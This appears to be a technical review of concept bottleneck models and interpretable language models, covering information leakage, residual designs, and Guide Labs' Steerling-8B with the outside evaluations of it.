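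In the bird task, the sequential and joint models passed on unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so no fixed number meant "yes" or "no". To correct a concept, Koh and colleagues therefore replaced its score with a very high or very low one from the training data. Corrections worked better when the models passed on probabilities, but the joint model's error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. All these results assume that the person making corrections never misjudges a concept.

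The bottleneck also reduced errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share each attribute, so an attribute appears against many backgrounds during training, which weakens its correlation with any one of them.

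Accuracy is no longer the main obstacle, since concept embedding models, which replace each concept's score with a vector, often match ordinary networks. Guide Labs has also built a language model, Steerling-8B, around roughly 33,000 labelled concepts. In 2025 and 2026, researchers mostly argued about how such models reach their accuracy and whether a concept's value still means what its name suggests.

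### How a concept score can contain the answer

The problem is leakage, which occurs when a concept's value carries information that its name does not describe. Suppose a model has to distinguish two equally common species, A and B, and its only concept is "brown wing". Both species have brown wings, so a model that uses only what the name describes has to guess.

Joint training can get around this. The concept predictor can give every A a score of 0.7 and every B a score of 0.6. Both scores are above 0.5, so both correctly count as "yes, brown wing". The label predictor then only has to check whether the score is above 0.65. For example, it could subtract 0.65 from the score and multiply by 100, which gives 5 for A and −5 for B, then convert the result into a probability of 99.3% for the right species.

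| Score for A and B | Concepts correct | Concept loss | Label loss | Species correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 100% | 0.431 | 0.693 | 50% |
| 0.70 and 0.60 | 100% | 0.434 | 0.007 | 100% |

The losses are the usual ones for yes-or-no predictions. Leakage adds 0.003 to the concept loss and lowers the label loss by 0.686, so λ would have to be over 200 for leakage to raise the total loss. Even then, scores of 0.651 and 0.649 could carry the same information while adding less to the concept loss. Pushing both scores towards 1 doesn't remove the problem either, since 0.99 and 0.98 can also encode the species.

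The problem appears when someone intervenes by correcting the concept score. Suppose a birdwatcher confirms that a B has a brown wing and raises the score from 0.6 to 1. The label predictor then computes 100 × (1 − 0.65) = 35 and predicts A with near certainty. If she does this for every bird, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though she has described every wing correctly.

### The experiments that found leakage

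In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with only one concept each and compared them with a label predictor given the concept's true value.

| Model | Error in knee grade, range over ten concepts |
|---|---|
| Label predictor given the true value | 0.59–0.80 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 |
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 |

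The joint models did far better with their estimates of a single concept than the label predictor did with its true value, and they nearly matched the 0.42 that a joint model reached with all ten concepts. An estimate of a concept shouldn't be much more useful than the concept itself, so each model's single score must have carried much more information about the knee than the concept's name suggested.

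Margeloiu and colleagues also made saliency maps of the bird concepts. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, whether training was joint or independent. This evidence is weaker because, as they acknowledge, existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottleneck models.

They recommended independent training. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage in sequential training as well, even though its concept predictor never receives the final labels. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained a network on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", so the correct answer was always no. They then fixed that network and trained a second one to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept probabilities. The second network was right 69% of the time, while the true concepts would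 have allowed only 50%.

The probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4". Two digits can both be far on the "not 4" side but at different distances, and the second network can learn which distances go with odd digits. Continuous scores therefore leak extra information even when training doesn't reward it, and joint training encourages the network to add more.

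In another of their experiments, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent concepts were true, but the model had labels for only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, which happens half the time; otherwise, it depends on the third. The true values of the two labeled concepts can therefore give an AUROC of at most 0.875, but a jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two concept scores also predicted the third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with the 0.5 expected for unrelated concepts.

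### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy can't detect leakage, as the brown-wing example shows. Parisini and colleagues measure it with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their concepts-task leakage score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ, y) − I(cᵢ, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the predicted score, cᵢ the true concept, I the mutual information and H(y) the total uncertainty about the label. In the example, the true concept carries no information about the species and the predicted score determines it, so the leakage score is 1, the maximum. A companion score, ICL, measures how much more information the predicted concepts carry about each other than the true ones do.

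Parisini and colleagues compared two models of simple 3D shapes that both predicted every concept and label correctly. When they replaced all the concept scores with the true values, one model was still as accurate as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 points less accurate than that predictor. Both leakage scores identified the worse model. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, while the correlation for an earlier measure of concept impurity ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

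Simpler measures of leakage compare accuracies. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, and counts any extra accuracy from the second as leakage. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures how far the model's accuracy exceeds the best achievable from the true concepts. A leaking model can pass this second test if it doesn't make good use of the leaked information or makes other mistakes.

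*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The shuffled labels carry no information about the image or its class, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. Models that round their concept values to yes or no stayed at or near chance. A "label-free" model, which normally gets its concept labels from other AI models, was almost as accurate as with the correct labels.

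### Preventing it

The most direct remedy is to round the scores. If 0.7 and 0.6 both become 1, the label predictor can't distinguish A from B. But rounding lowers accuracy, as *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) notes, because it also discards real uncertainty about whether the wing is brown. A compromise is to treat the score as a probability, draw several yes-or-no values from it, and average the predictions. In the example, A birds would get a "yes" in 70% of draws and B birds in 60%. The average predictions for the two species could then differ by at most 0.1, whereas the raw scores allowed the predictor to tell them apart with near-certainty.

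Not everyone agrees that rounding concepts solves the leakage problem. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together capture a lot about the digit images. Parisini and colleagues would not count this as leakage, because their score subtracts the information that the true labels provide. By their definition, rounded and independently trained concepts have no leakage, but a reader may still misunderstand why a set of concepts is useful.

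Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as λ rose but levelled off above zero, and that λ values above about 10 often harmed learning of the main task. They also found more leakage when the label predictor was too simple. On a task that needed a non-linear label predictor, a linear one led to more leakage in seven of nine comparisons, because the concept scores had to make up for what it couldn't compute. Using a simpler label predictor to make the model easier to interpret can therefore make its concepts less trustworthy.

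*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) analyses the problem using information bottleneck theory, in which a representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about a concept, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. The usual concept loss rewards only sufficiency. In the brown-wing example, scores of 0.7 and 0.6 are sufficient but not minimal, so to reduce leakage, a loss would have to penalise the difference between them. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* instead restricts which concepts may affect one another and the answer, and reports that this reduces leakage.

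### When the labelled concepts are not enough

Every remedy for leakage is harder to accept when the concepts alone can't determine the answer. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the labelled concepts, such as tumour grade, describe only the local tissue. A model trained for accuracy may encode signs of spread in its score for tumour grade. When they removed concepts from their datasets, leakage rose in 14 of 15 comparisons.

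They conclude that if nobody can supply the missing concepts, the task doesn't suit a concept-based model. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues instead, in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, that banning leakage would make these models too inaccurate to use, because concept sets are nearly always incomplete in practice. He proposes allowing extra information but keeping it away from the part of the model that a person corrects.

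The simplest way to do this is to add a residual, a side channel that carries what the named concepts leave out. Koh and colleagues had already warned that a residual prevents clean interventions. If it also detects brown wings, correcting the "brown wing" concept changes only one of the two places where the model uses that information. Espinosa Zarlenga's answer is an additional loss:

L_int = L_Y(f(g(x) with every concept set to its true value), y)

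This loss penalises wrong answers given after a person has corrected all the concepts. The label predictor therefore has to use the corrected concepts, while the residual learns what they leave out. Adding the loss to one type of model lengthened training by only about 10%.

He tested it on CUB-200 with 22 concepts and a residual of 500 unlabelled units. The model identified 73.3% of species correctly, compared with 47.6% for an independent bottleneck with the same concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well. The model with the residual also kept improving as he corrected concepts. For each species, he then listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.3 units on average, about as many as the lists from two independent bottlenecks trained from different starting points (4.5). Without L_int, the overlap was 2.0.

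This is good evidence that the labelled concepts still help determine the answers, but it doesn't measure how much of each answer comes from the 500 other units, whose individual weights may be small but can add up. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanation is partial, but argues that a leak-free model is no better, since its concepts are just as incomplete. However, although the leak-free model is often wrong, its concepts determine its answer, so a reader can trace the mistake. With a residual, the same 22 concepts may lead to different answers for reasons the reader can't see.

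He also sets aside the risk that a model will use spurious clues, because all deep networks share it. But in Koh and colleagues' experiment with changed backgrounds, avoiding such clues was one of the bottleneck's advantages. Adding a residual with access to the background may remove that advantage.

Concept embedding models allow extra information without a separate channel. Each concept has one vector for "present" and another for "absent", and both depend on the image, so they can also hold a lot of detail about the class. Parisini and colleagues point to earlier results on birds in which removing up to 90% of the concepts barely affected accuracy, which suggests that the accuracy comes mostly from the extra information.

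These models usually respond well to corrections, but that is weaker evidence than it seems. Because some concepts are set to their true values during training, the models can learn to put more information about the class into whichever vector is correct for the image. A correction then selects the vector with that extra information. Parisini and colleagues found signs of this on two of five datasets.

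### Stopping the residual from taking over

Deliberately setting a model's concepts to wrong values can show how much it relies on its residual. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models* (2023) argues that if the concept set is complete, accuracy should then drop nearly to chance. If it doesn't, the residual must be supplying the answer. Correcting concepts reveals less, because models with substantial leakage still improve.

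An orthogonality loss, which VisCoIN uses to discourage duplicate concepts, can also reduce overlap between the concepts and the residual. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes its use in concept bottleneck generative models, where it encourages the vectors for unknown concepts to be perpendicular to those for known ones. For example, if "brown wing" has the vector (1, 0) and the residual is (0.6, 0.8), their dot product is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. Training can reduce this to zero by turning the residual to (0, 1).

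But perpendicular vectors can still share information. Suppose the residual is (0, 1) whenever the wing is brown and (0, −1) whenever it isn't. The residual is perpendicular to (1, 0) in both cases, so the loss is zero, but you can always tell the wing colour from it. Mahinpei and colleagues found a similar problem with concept whitening, which removes correlations between concepts. They could still predict each concept from the units assigned to others. They recommend minimising mutual information instead, which would also penalise the dependence in this example. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement*, minimising mutual information was the only method that did not get substantially worse on CIFAR-100, where the concept set is incomplete. But mutual information is hard to estimate when the residual has many dimensions.

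Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, directly penalise the model's reliance on the residual, which makes the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability adjustable.

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero and colleagues change how the residual learns. Their example adds a residual r to a prediction F made from the concepts. Suppose the target is 10 and the best prediction from the concepts alone is 7. If F and r learn together from the error (F + r − 10)², then F = 7 with r = 3 and F = 0 with r = 10 both reduce it to zero. When r learns faster, F may stop learning before it becomes useful.

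They avoid this by training the concept part on its own error, (F − 10)², and the residual on (F + r − 10)² with a stop-gradient around F. The stop-gradient treats F as a fixed number when parameter updates are calculated, so the residual's loss can't alter the concept part. F therefore reaches 7 and the residual learns the remaining 3. Switching the residual off later leaves the same concept model that training without a residual would have produced.

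They also want an intervention to have the same effect with the residual as without it. If deleting "round" lowers the concept model's score for "apple" by 0.5, it should lower the full model's score by 0.5 too. An added residual that doesn't depend on the concept scores meets this condition. In their small language models, an unconstrained residual reduced the effect of interventions to about a third, whereas a residual trained to meet both conditions preserved most of the effect. Even so, a drop of 0.5 won't change the answer if the residual has added 10 in favour of "apple".

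Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, think that correcting a concept should also change the residual. They model the concepts and the residual with one joint normal distribution and learn its covariance. If a concept has a variance of 1 and its covariance with a residual unit is 0.5, raising the concept by 2 raises the expected value of that unit by 1. They report that their model is more accurate than competing models when the concept set is incomplete, and that interventions still work.

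The two designs reflect different views of what a correction is for. In Barbiero and colleagues' version, a reader can predict a correction's effect from the concept model alone. In Marcou and colleagues' version, correcting a wing's color to brown also updates the model's other inferences, which should help it reach the right answer but makes the correction's effect harder to predict.

### Concept labels made by other models

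Because human labels are expensive, many recent systems use labels from other AI models. A language model generates concepts for the task, and a vision-language model scores how well each fits an image. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that these label-free systems still tend to predict less accurately than ordinary networks, so their concept sets are incomplete too. They also need concepts that can be described in words and a labelling model that is accurate on the subject, which rules out some specialised tasks.

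Leakage is a particular risk here because the scores usually measure how similar an image is to a phrase. Parisini and colleagues point out that such scores can reflect much more about the image than the phrase mentions. This may explain why the label-free model did so well with shuffled labels.

The labels may also be wrong. Barbiero and colleagues tested this with redness, using copies of a handwritten digit image, each made redder than the last so that the right order was known. They used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to score each copy against the word "red". They also showed pairs of copies to Moondream2 and Qwen2, two models that answer questions about images, and asked which copy was redder. They asked each model three times per pair and took the majority answer.

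The three models disagreed with each other in most cases and often got the order wrong. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the two images swapped places, so their answers didn't form a consistent ranking. None of the three is among the strongest models of 2026, and redness is only one concept, but researchers commonly use models like these to produce concept labels. A bottleneck trained on such labels could predict them with perfect accuracy and still be wrong about what is red.

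Barbiero and colleagues then repaired Moondream2, which had made the most mistakes, without retraining it. They created prototype images ordered by redness and passed them through the model's image encoder. They then gave each test image the rank of the prototype whose encoding was closest to its own. The resulting order was perfect, so the encodings already contained the information about redness, and the error probably arose when the model turned that information into an answer.

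The repair worked because software can generate images in an exact order of redness. It can't do the same for bone spurs, so a radiologist would have to put the reference x-rays in order.

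## Interpretability losses in language models

A bird classifier can work with about a hundred concepts, but a language model has to handle text about anything and choose each token, a word or piece of a word, from a vocabulary that can exceed 100,000. A concept bottleneck for general text therefore needs tens of thousands of concepts, labels for billions of passages, and a way to represent the grammar and detail that the concepts don't cover.

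Narrow tasks avoid most of this. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025), used ChatGPT to define concepts for classifying reviews and news stories. The news concepts included sport, business and technology. According to Gao and colleagues, the design adds a residual beside the bottleneck and uses adversarial training to keep concept information out of it. Typically, a second network is trained to predict the concepts from the residual, while the main model is trained to make those predictions fail. This is stricter than an orthogonality loss, but it shows only that one particular network can't recover the information, and a stronger one might. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that the concept sets are far too narrow to supervise a model trained on web text, code and mathematics.

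### Steerling-8B and its five conditions

That paper, from August 2026, is Guide Labs' account of its own eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B. The company chose the metrics as well as the design. The paper starts from five conditions that an explanation should meet and assigns part of the training recipe to each.

| Condition | Requirement | Part of the recipe that serves it |
|---|---|---|
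| Nativeness | The concepts in the explanation take part in computing the output | Concept module |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts how much an intervention will change the output, to within a tolerance ξ | Concept module |
| Validity | Training has exposed the model to the kind of change the intervention makes | Masking objective |
| Interpretation | Each concept's name and description fit what it encodes | Concept labels and interpretability losses |
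| Coverage | The concepts account for at least a fraction ζ of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest | Interpretability losses |

Guide Labs calls the first three conditions causal faithfulness and the last two semantic faithfulness. A concept labelled "sports" that also encodes gender can meet the first three, because its contribution still predicts what happens when someone changes the concept. It fails on interpretation, which is where this scheme places leakage. The definition doesn't set values for ξ or ζ, so the designer chooses how much of a prediction the concepts must explain.

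### Atlas: 33,732 concepts without human labels

In Guide Labs' labelling pipeline, Atlas, the language model Mistral-Small-3.1 first attached free-form tags to 44 million short passages, called chunks, producing 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones. Mistral then named the remaining clusters, and several rounds of merging near-duplicates left 33,732 labels, nearly all topics. Guide Labs then trained a small annotator on 2.3 million chunks and ran it over the whole corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

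Guide Labs checked the labels by having Mistral score their relevance to a chunk from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the merged concepts 3.50, and the annotator's predictions, which are the kind of label Steerling trained on, 2.94. Guide Labs counts a score of 2 as a success, although its instructions to Mistral define 2 as a tangential connection or surface-level mention. Mistral also wrote the original tags, but it doesn't seem to be a lenient judge, since people who rated samples of 50 chunks scored the tags and merged concepts about 0.4 points higher than it did. Guide Labs reports no such human check for the annotator's predictions.

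In a separate human study, Guide Labs tested whether the concept names mean anything to people. For each of 100 concepts, it listed the words with the highest lift, which is a word's frequency in chunks labelled with the concept divided by its overall frequency. Nine people saw only these lists, proposed names, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They answered yes in 55% of cases, rated 27% as borderline, and called 17% incoherent or noisy.

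Eight people then rated candidate names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The Atlas names averaged 3.98 on a five-point scale, and the human ones 3.50. Names borrowed from different concepts with similar labels averaged 2.72, so the raters weren't simply approving any plausible name. The comparison somewhat favoured Mistral, which had seen 50 to 100 tags from each cluster before naming it, while the people who wrote the human names had only the word lists. The study supports the naming procedure on a small sample, but it tests only the labels in the data, not whether Steerling's own units behave as their names suggest.

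### The concept module

At each position in the text, Steerling computes a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model passes h straight to the output layer, which gives each token y a score, or logit, by taking the dot product of h with a vector W_y. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part, k̂, is a weighted sum of the labelled concepts. Each has a learned vector Kᵢ, and its activation kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is its weight. The unknown part, û, is a similar sum over 101,196 concepts that have no labels and take whatever meaning training gives them. The residual, ε, is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, the logit splits the same way:

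ℓ_y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose the token is "goal" and the concept "football" has an activation of 0.9. If its vector adds 2 to the logit at full activation, it contributes 1.8 here. If the other known concepts contribute −0.1, the unknown ones 1.0 and the residual 0.3, the logit is 3.0. Setting "football" to zero and holding everything else fixed lowers the logit by exactly 1.8, so the module satisfies agreement with a tolerance of zero.

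The split is exact because any vector equals any other vector plus the difference between them, and ε is that difference. A module with random concepts would give an equally exact explanation, so the meaning has to come from the labels and losses. Guide Labs acknowledges that such a decomposition can be vacuous if the model relies mostly on the residual.

### Masking as a way to remove a word

To find out how much an input word mattered, someone has to take it away, and most language models have never learned what a missing word looks like. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in gaps. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token and minimises

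L_LM = average over masked positions of −log p(correct token)

The model generates blocks of 64 tokens in order and can attend in both directions within each block. The mask token appeared often in training, so masking a word produces an input like those the model was trained on, as validity requires.

Guide Labs, however, uses Integrated Gradients rather than masking each word and comparing the outputs. This method averages the logit's slopes at points on a line from the mask token's vector to the word's vector. Training covers both ends of this line but not the blends in between. The method's starting point is therefore valid, but the claim that the whole path consists of states covered in training is overstated.

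Steerling also retrieves training chunks that resemble its output. Guide Labs describes this as similarity, not as evidence that those chunks caused the output. The similarity is measured indirectly, because the stored vectors come from the annotator's encoder and another small network translates Steerling's hidden states to match them.

### The interpretability losses

The concept loss has to deal with labels that say only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk. It combines the activations at the chunk's masked positions into the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

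k_c(chunk) = 1 − Πₜ(1 − k_c,ₜ)

It then compares this with the label y_c, which is 1 or 0, and averages over all n concepts:

L_concept = −(1/n) Σ_c [y_c log k_c(chunk) + (1 − y_c) log(1 − k_c(chunk))]

One token with an activation of 0.87 satisfies a positive label just as well as 100 tokens with activations of 0.02 each, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ is also about 0.87. The loss therefore trains the model to detect which concepts a passage contains, but not to locate them.

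Steerling's final concept loss of 0.002 is an average over labels that are nearly all zero, so it is weak evidence that the model detects concepts accurately. In Guide Labs' check of the annotator, each chunk had about eight predicted concepts. At that rate, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply what the labelled ones leave out:

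L_rec = average over masked positions of ‖û − (h − k̂*)‖²

Here k̂* is the known part computed from the labels instead of the model's predictions. When the known concepts match their labels and û equals its target, the residual is zero.

The independence loss discourages the unknown concepts from repeating the known ones. Let Φ and Ψ be tables of the known and unknown parts at M masked positions, with their averages subtracted, and let d be 4,096. The loss adds up the squared entries of ΨᵀΦ, which measure how each number in one part varies with each number in the other:

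L_indep = ‖ΨᵀΦ‖² / (d²(M − 1))

This would catch the residual in the earlier example, which stayed perpendicular to "brown wing" but pointed up or down depending on the wing's colour, but it can't catch every dependence. For example, if a known value is −1, 0 or 1 equally often and the unknown value is its square, their covariance is zero, even though you can tell from the unknown value whether the known one is zero. Guide Labs argues that a linear measure is the right one because the output layer is linear. That argument works for calculating contributions to the output, but not for checking whether û contains hidden information about a named concept.

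Training adds these three losses to L_LM with a weight of 1 each. The reconstruction and independence losses directly update only the part of the module that predicts unknown concepts.

### Schedules and repairs

Early in training, Steerling's predicted concepts are unreliable, and the prediction loss could push extra information into them. Guide Labs therefore often replaces them with the labels, a technique called teacher forcing. This resembles Koh and colleagues' independent training, but Guide Labs phases it out so that the model learns to work without labels.

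| Setting | Pretraining (1.2 trillion tokens) | Mid-training (150 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of using labels for the known part | Falls from 100% to 50% by the halfway point | Falls from 50% to 0% |
| Chance of using the target h − k̂* for the unknown part | Falls from 100% to 50% over the run | 0% |
| Dropout on the residual | 10% | 30% |
| Share of tokens masked | Centre rises from 20% to 80% | Uniform between 5% and 95% |

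The timing of label use during pretraining affects how well a model's concepts match their names. Guide Labs tested this on a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, using a metric called known concept alignment. Mistral rates from 1 to 5 how well the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most fit the concept's name. Alignment stalled near 2.6 when label use fell to zero during pretraining, but reached about 3.7 when label use never fell below 50%. The model predicted text equally well in both cases.

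The full run had other problems that small experiments had not revealed. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter as masking became heavier. The independence loss rose sharply in the final third. The model also responded poorly to steering, which adds a concept's vector to the hidden states in several layers to bring that concept into the text. Steering worked especially poorly for rarer concepts, roughly a third of which never activated, however strong the steering was.

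Mid-training restored uniform masking and added two steering losses, applied in four short phases to text with token-level labels. At the positions where training injects concept c, they are

L_respond = average of −log k_c

L_express = average of −log(probability given to the words most typical of c)

The first loss rewards the concept's activation, and the second rewards its effect on the wording. Mistral scored generated text from 0 to 2 for the concept's presence and for quality, across 72 concepts. The harmonic mean of the two scores rose from 1.020 to 1.148. The pretrained model scored 1.156 when the prompt named and described the concept. Steering through the concept module is therefore possible, but by this measure it has no clear advantage over describing the concept in the prompt.

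The concept module's exactness doesn't extend to this kind of steering either. Later layers transform the added vector before it reaches the module, so a user can no longer work out from a concept's contribution to the logit how much the output will change.

### How much the named concepts explain

Guide Labs measures coverage by adding the absolute contributions of the known and unknown parts, then dividing by that sum plus the residual's absolute contribution. In the "goal" example, this is (1.7 + 1.0)/(1.7 + 1.0 + 0.3), or 90%. Steerling scored 85.1% after pretraining, 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests.

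The coverage figure counts unlabelled concepts as explained. If the named concepts in the example contributed nothing and the unlabelled ones contributed 2.7, coverage would still be 90%. The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to fill whatever gap the labels leave, so high coverage doesn't show that people can understand most of a prediction. Instruction tuning also raised the independence loss from 1.546 to 2.863, meaning the known and unknown parts overlapped more.

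Even with so many unlabelled concepts, Steerling needed its residual. When Guide Labs removed it from a small model, coverage became 100% by construction, but accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, was about 31% instead of 36%, compared with 25% for guessing. The company kept the residual because it couldn't tell how this loss would grow at larger scale.

Explanations remain long. After mid-training, up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position, plus the residual.

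### Scaling experiments and comparisons with other models

To measure how much the concept module increases loss, Guide Labs trained ordinary left-to-right models and diffusion models like Steerling, each with and without the module. It varied model size at several fixed computing budgets and found the lowest loss at each. The trend lines imply the following gains.

| Type of model | Fall in loss per tenfold increase in compute, without concepts | With concepts |
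|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 12.9% | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | 11.5% | 15.3% |

These results are evidence against a penalty that grows with scale, because loss fell faster with scale in the models with concepts. Guide Labs recognises that part of this advantage is an artefact. Every model had the same concept library, which made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling, so it handicapped the small models more than the large ones.

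Guide Labs's experiments don't show that the concept module adds a constant penalty to the loss. Guide Labs concludes that the offset is small and fixed, but the offset it describes is a shift in the exponents of the trend lines. When exponents differ, the gap in loss changes with compute.

Guide Labs cites a range of three orders of magnitude of compute, but the budgets for models with and without concepts overlap only between about 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², several hundred times the top of the overlap, and has no opaque counterpart trained on the same data. The best fit to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and a straight-line extrapolation predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72, much closer to the first prediction but worse than both.

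The interpretability metrics improved with compute too. Alignment depended mainly on the amount of training text, whereas the concept and independence losses depended mainly on model size. No single split of a fixed compute budget between model size and training text was best for every metric. Extrapolation predicted an alignment of 3.87 for Steerling, reasonably close to the actual 3.77. For the independence loss, a fit on compute alone predicted 2.16, and a fit on model size and data predicted 0.62. The actual loss was 1.55, better than the first prediction but much worse than the second.

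There is no otherwise identical model trained without the interpretability loss, so the closest available comparison is with open models of similar size. Those models' scores come mostly from their developers' reports. The two columns below average different sets of benchmarks.

| Model | Base model, average score (%) | After instruction tuning, average score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
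| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much compute. Steerling's base score is about 11% below their average, close to the 10% that Guide Labs reports. After instruction tuning, the gap is 26%. LLaDA is the most similar, since it is also a diffusion model and Guide Labs borrowed much of LLaDA's tuning recipe. Steerling trails it by 10 points before tuning and 21 after. Differences in compute and data could explain much or all of this, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap is due to interpretability. It does show that a model with a large concept module can reach the level of older small models, which are far from the strongest of 2026.

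### Outside tests of Steerling

Barbiero and colleagues examined the public version of Steerling in June 2026. They are a separate team from Guide Labs, although Barbiero later commented on a draft of Guide Labs' paper. They asked whether the model's prediction can change while a chosen set of labelled concepts stays the same. Their score compares the slopes of the prediction with those of the concepts. It ranges from 0, if every small change in the prediction comes with a change in the concepts, to 1, if none does.

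With the roughly 500 most active labelled concepts, the score fell below 0.1. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that predictions depend almost entirely on about 1.5% of the labelled vocabulary. Around 4,096 independent concept values would fix the hidden state completely and make the score zero for any model, but 500 is well below that, so the low score isn't trivial.

The calculation excluded the unlabelled concepts, so the result measures how concentrated the dependence on labelled concepts is, not how much the unlabelled ones contribute to an ordinary prediction. The test also doesn't check whether the 500 concepts encode what their names suggest.

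Five hundred concepts are too many for a person to inspect. When Barbiero and colleagues switched off all but the 16 most active, the score fell to nearly zero, but the model's predictions got worse. They present this as a demonstration that a user can shorten the list without retraining, not as a setting for practical use.

Researchers applied the same kind of score to chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many language models write before an answer. They repeatedly asked Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, for a prediction with an explanation. The score stayed above 0.8, which means the next-token prediction was largely insensitive to the directions that affected the explanation. This is a reason to doubt that written reasoning fully describes the model's computation. The reasoning may still be useful, because a model's earlier text is part of its input as it continues, and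 deleting a step could change the answer. The score doesn't test this, since it measures only the effect of small changes inside the model.

### Five small models on the same stories

Barbiero and colleagues also ran the matched comparison that Steerling lacks, at a much smaller scale. They trained five language models from scratch on simple stories based on the TinyStories dataset. All five used the same underlying GPT-2 architecture and a 2,000-token vocabulary. The four interpretable models had 623 concepts, extracted with the Atlas method, and used teacher forcing to limit leakage.

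They compared the models by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing. Lower is better.

| Model | Residual | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque model | No concepts | Reference |
| Plain concept bottleneck | None | More than ten times the reference |
| Bottleneck with a free residual | No constraints | Within a small factor of the reference |
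| Steerling-like model | Losses limit its interference with the concepts | Within a small factor of the reference |
| Barbiero and colleagues' design | Cannot alter how the concept part learns | Matches the reference |

The interpretable models differ most in how much a concept still affects the output once a residual is present. The earlier intervention results showed that concepts have far less effect with a free residual than with Barbiero and colleagues' design. The models differ less in how accurately they predict concepts, since all four learned them through the same kind of loss on the labels. The Steerling-like model needs a different kind of intervention, so the causal effect of its concepts isn't directly comparable with the others'.

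A tenfold difference in perplexity is a difference of 2.3 in the loss per token, about twenty times the gap between Steerling's predicted and actual loss. Predicting these stories from 623 named concepts alone increases the loss by roughly that much. The residual reverses this increase by adding information that the concepts don't explain.

### Whether the cost is fixed, growing or avoidable

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. Their experiment supports this for predictive accuracy, since one of their interpretable models matched the opaque one. However, switching off that model's residual turns it back into the plain concept model, which has much higher perplexity. The model therefore relies on the residual for its accuracy, and the named concepts explain its predictions only in part.

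Steerling makes the same trade-off, but it is harder to see because unlabelled concepts count towards coverage. Accuracy fell when Guide Labs removed the residual, even though more than 100,000 unlabelled concepts remained.

On this evidence, a performance penalty that grows with scale is unlikely within the small range that Guide Labs tested, but nobody has measured it at Steerling's scale. A fixed penalty is possible, but the scaling experiments don't demonstrate one. A designer can avoid most of the penalty by letting unnamed information into the prediction. If the whole prediction must pass through named concepts, the penalty is large in the one direct test. No experiment here shows whether a bigger vocabulary or model would remove it.

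## Constraining the computation instead of the concepts: aligned weights, sparse weights and modules

Even when a model makes every prediction from named concepts, it still computes those concepts with a deep network that nobody can follow. Some designers therefore constrain the computation itself, to try to make its steps traceable by a person, and don't decide in advance what the network's units will represent.

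### Aligned weights

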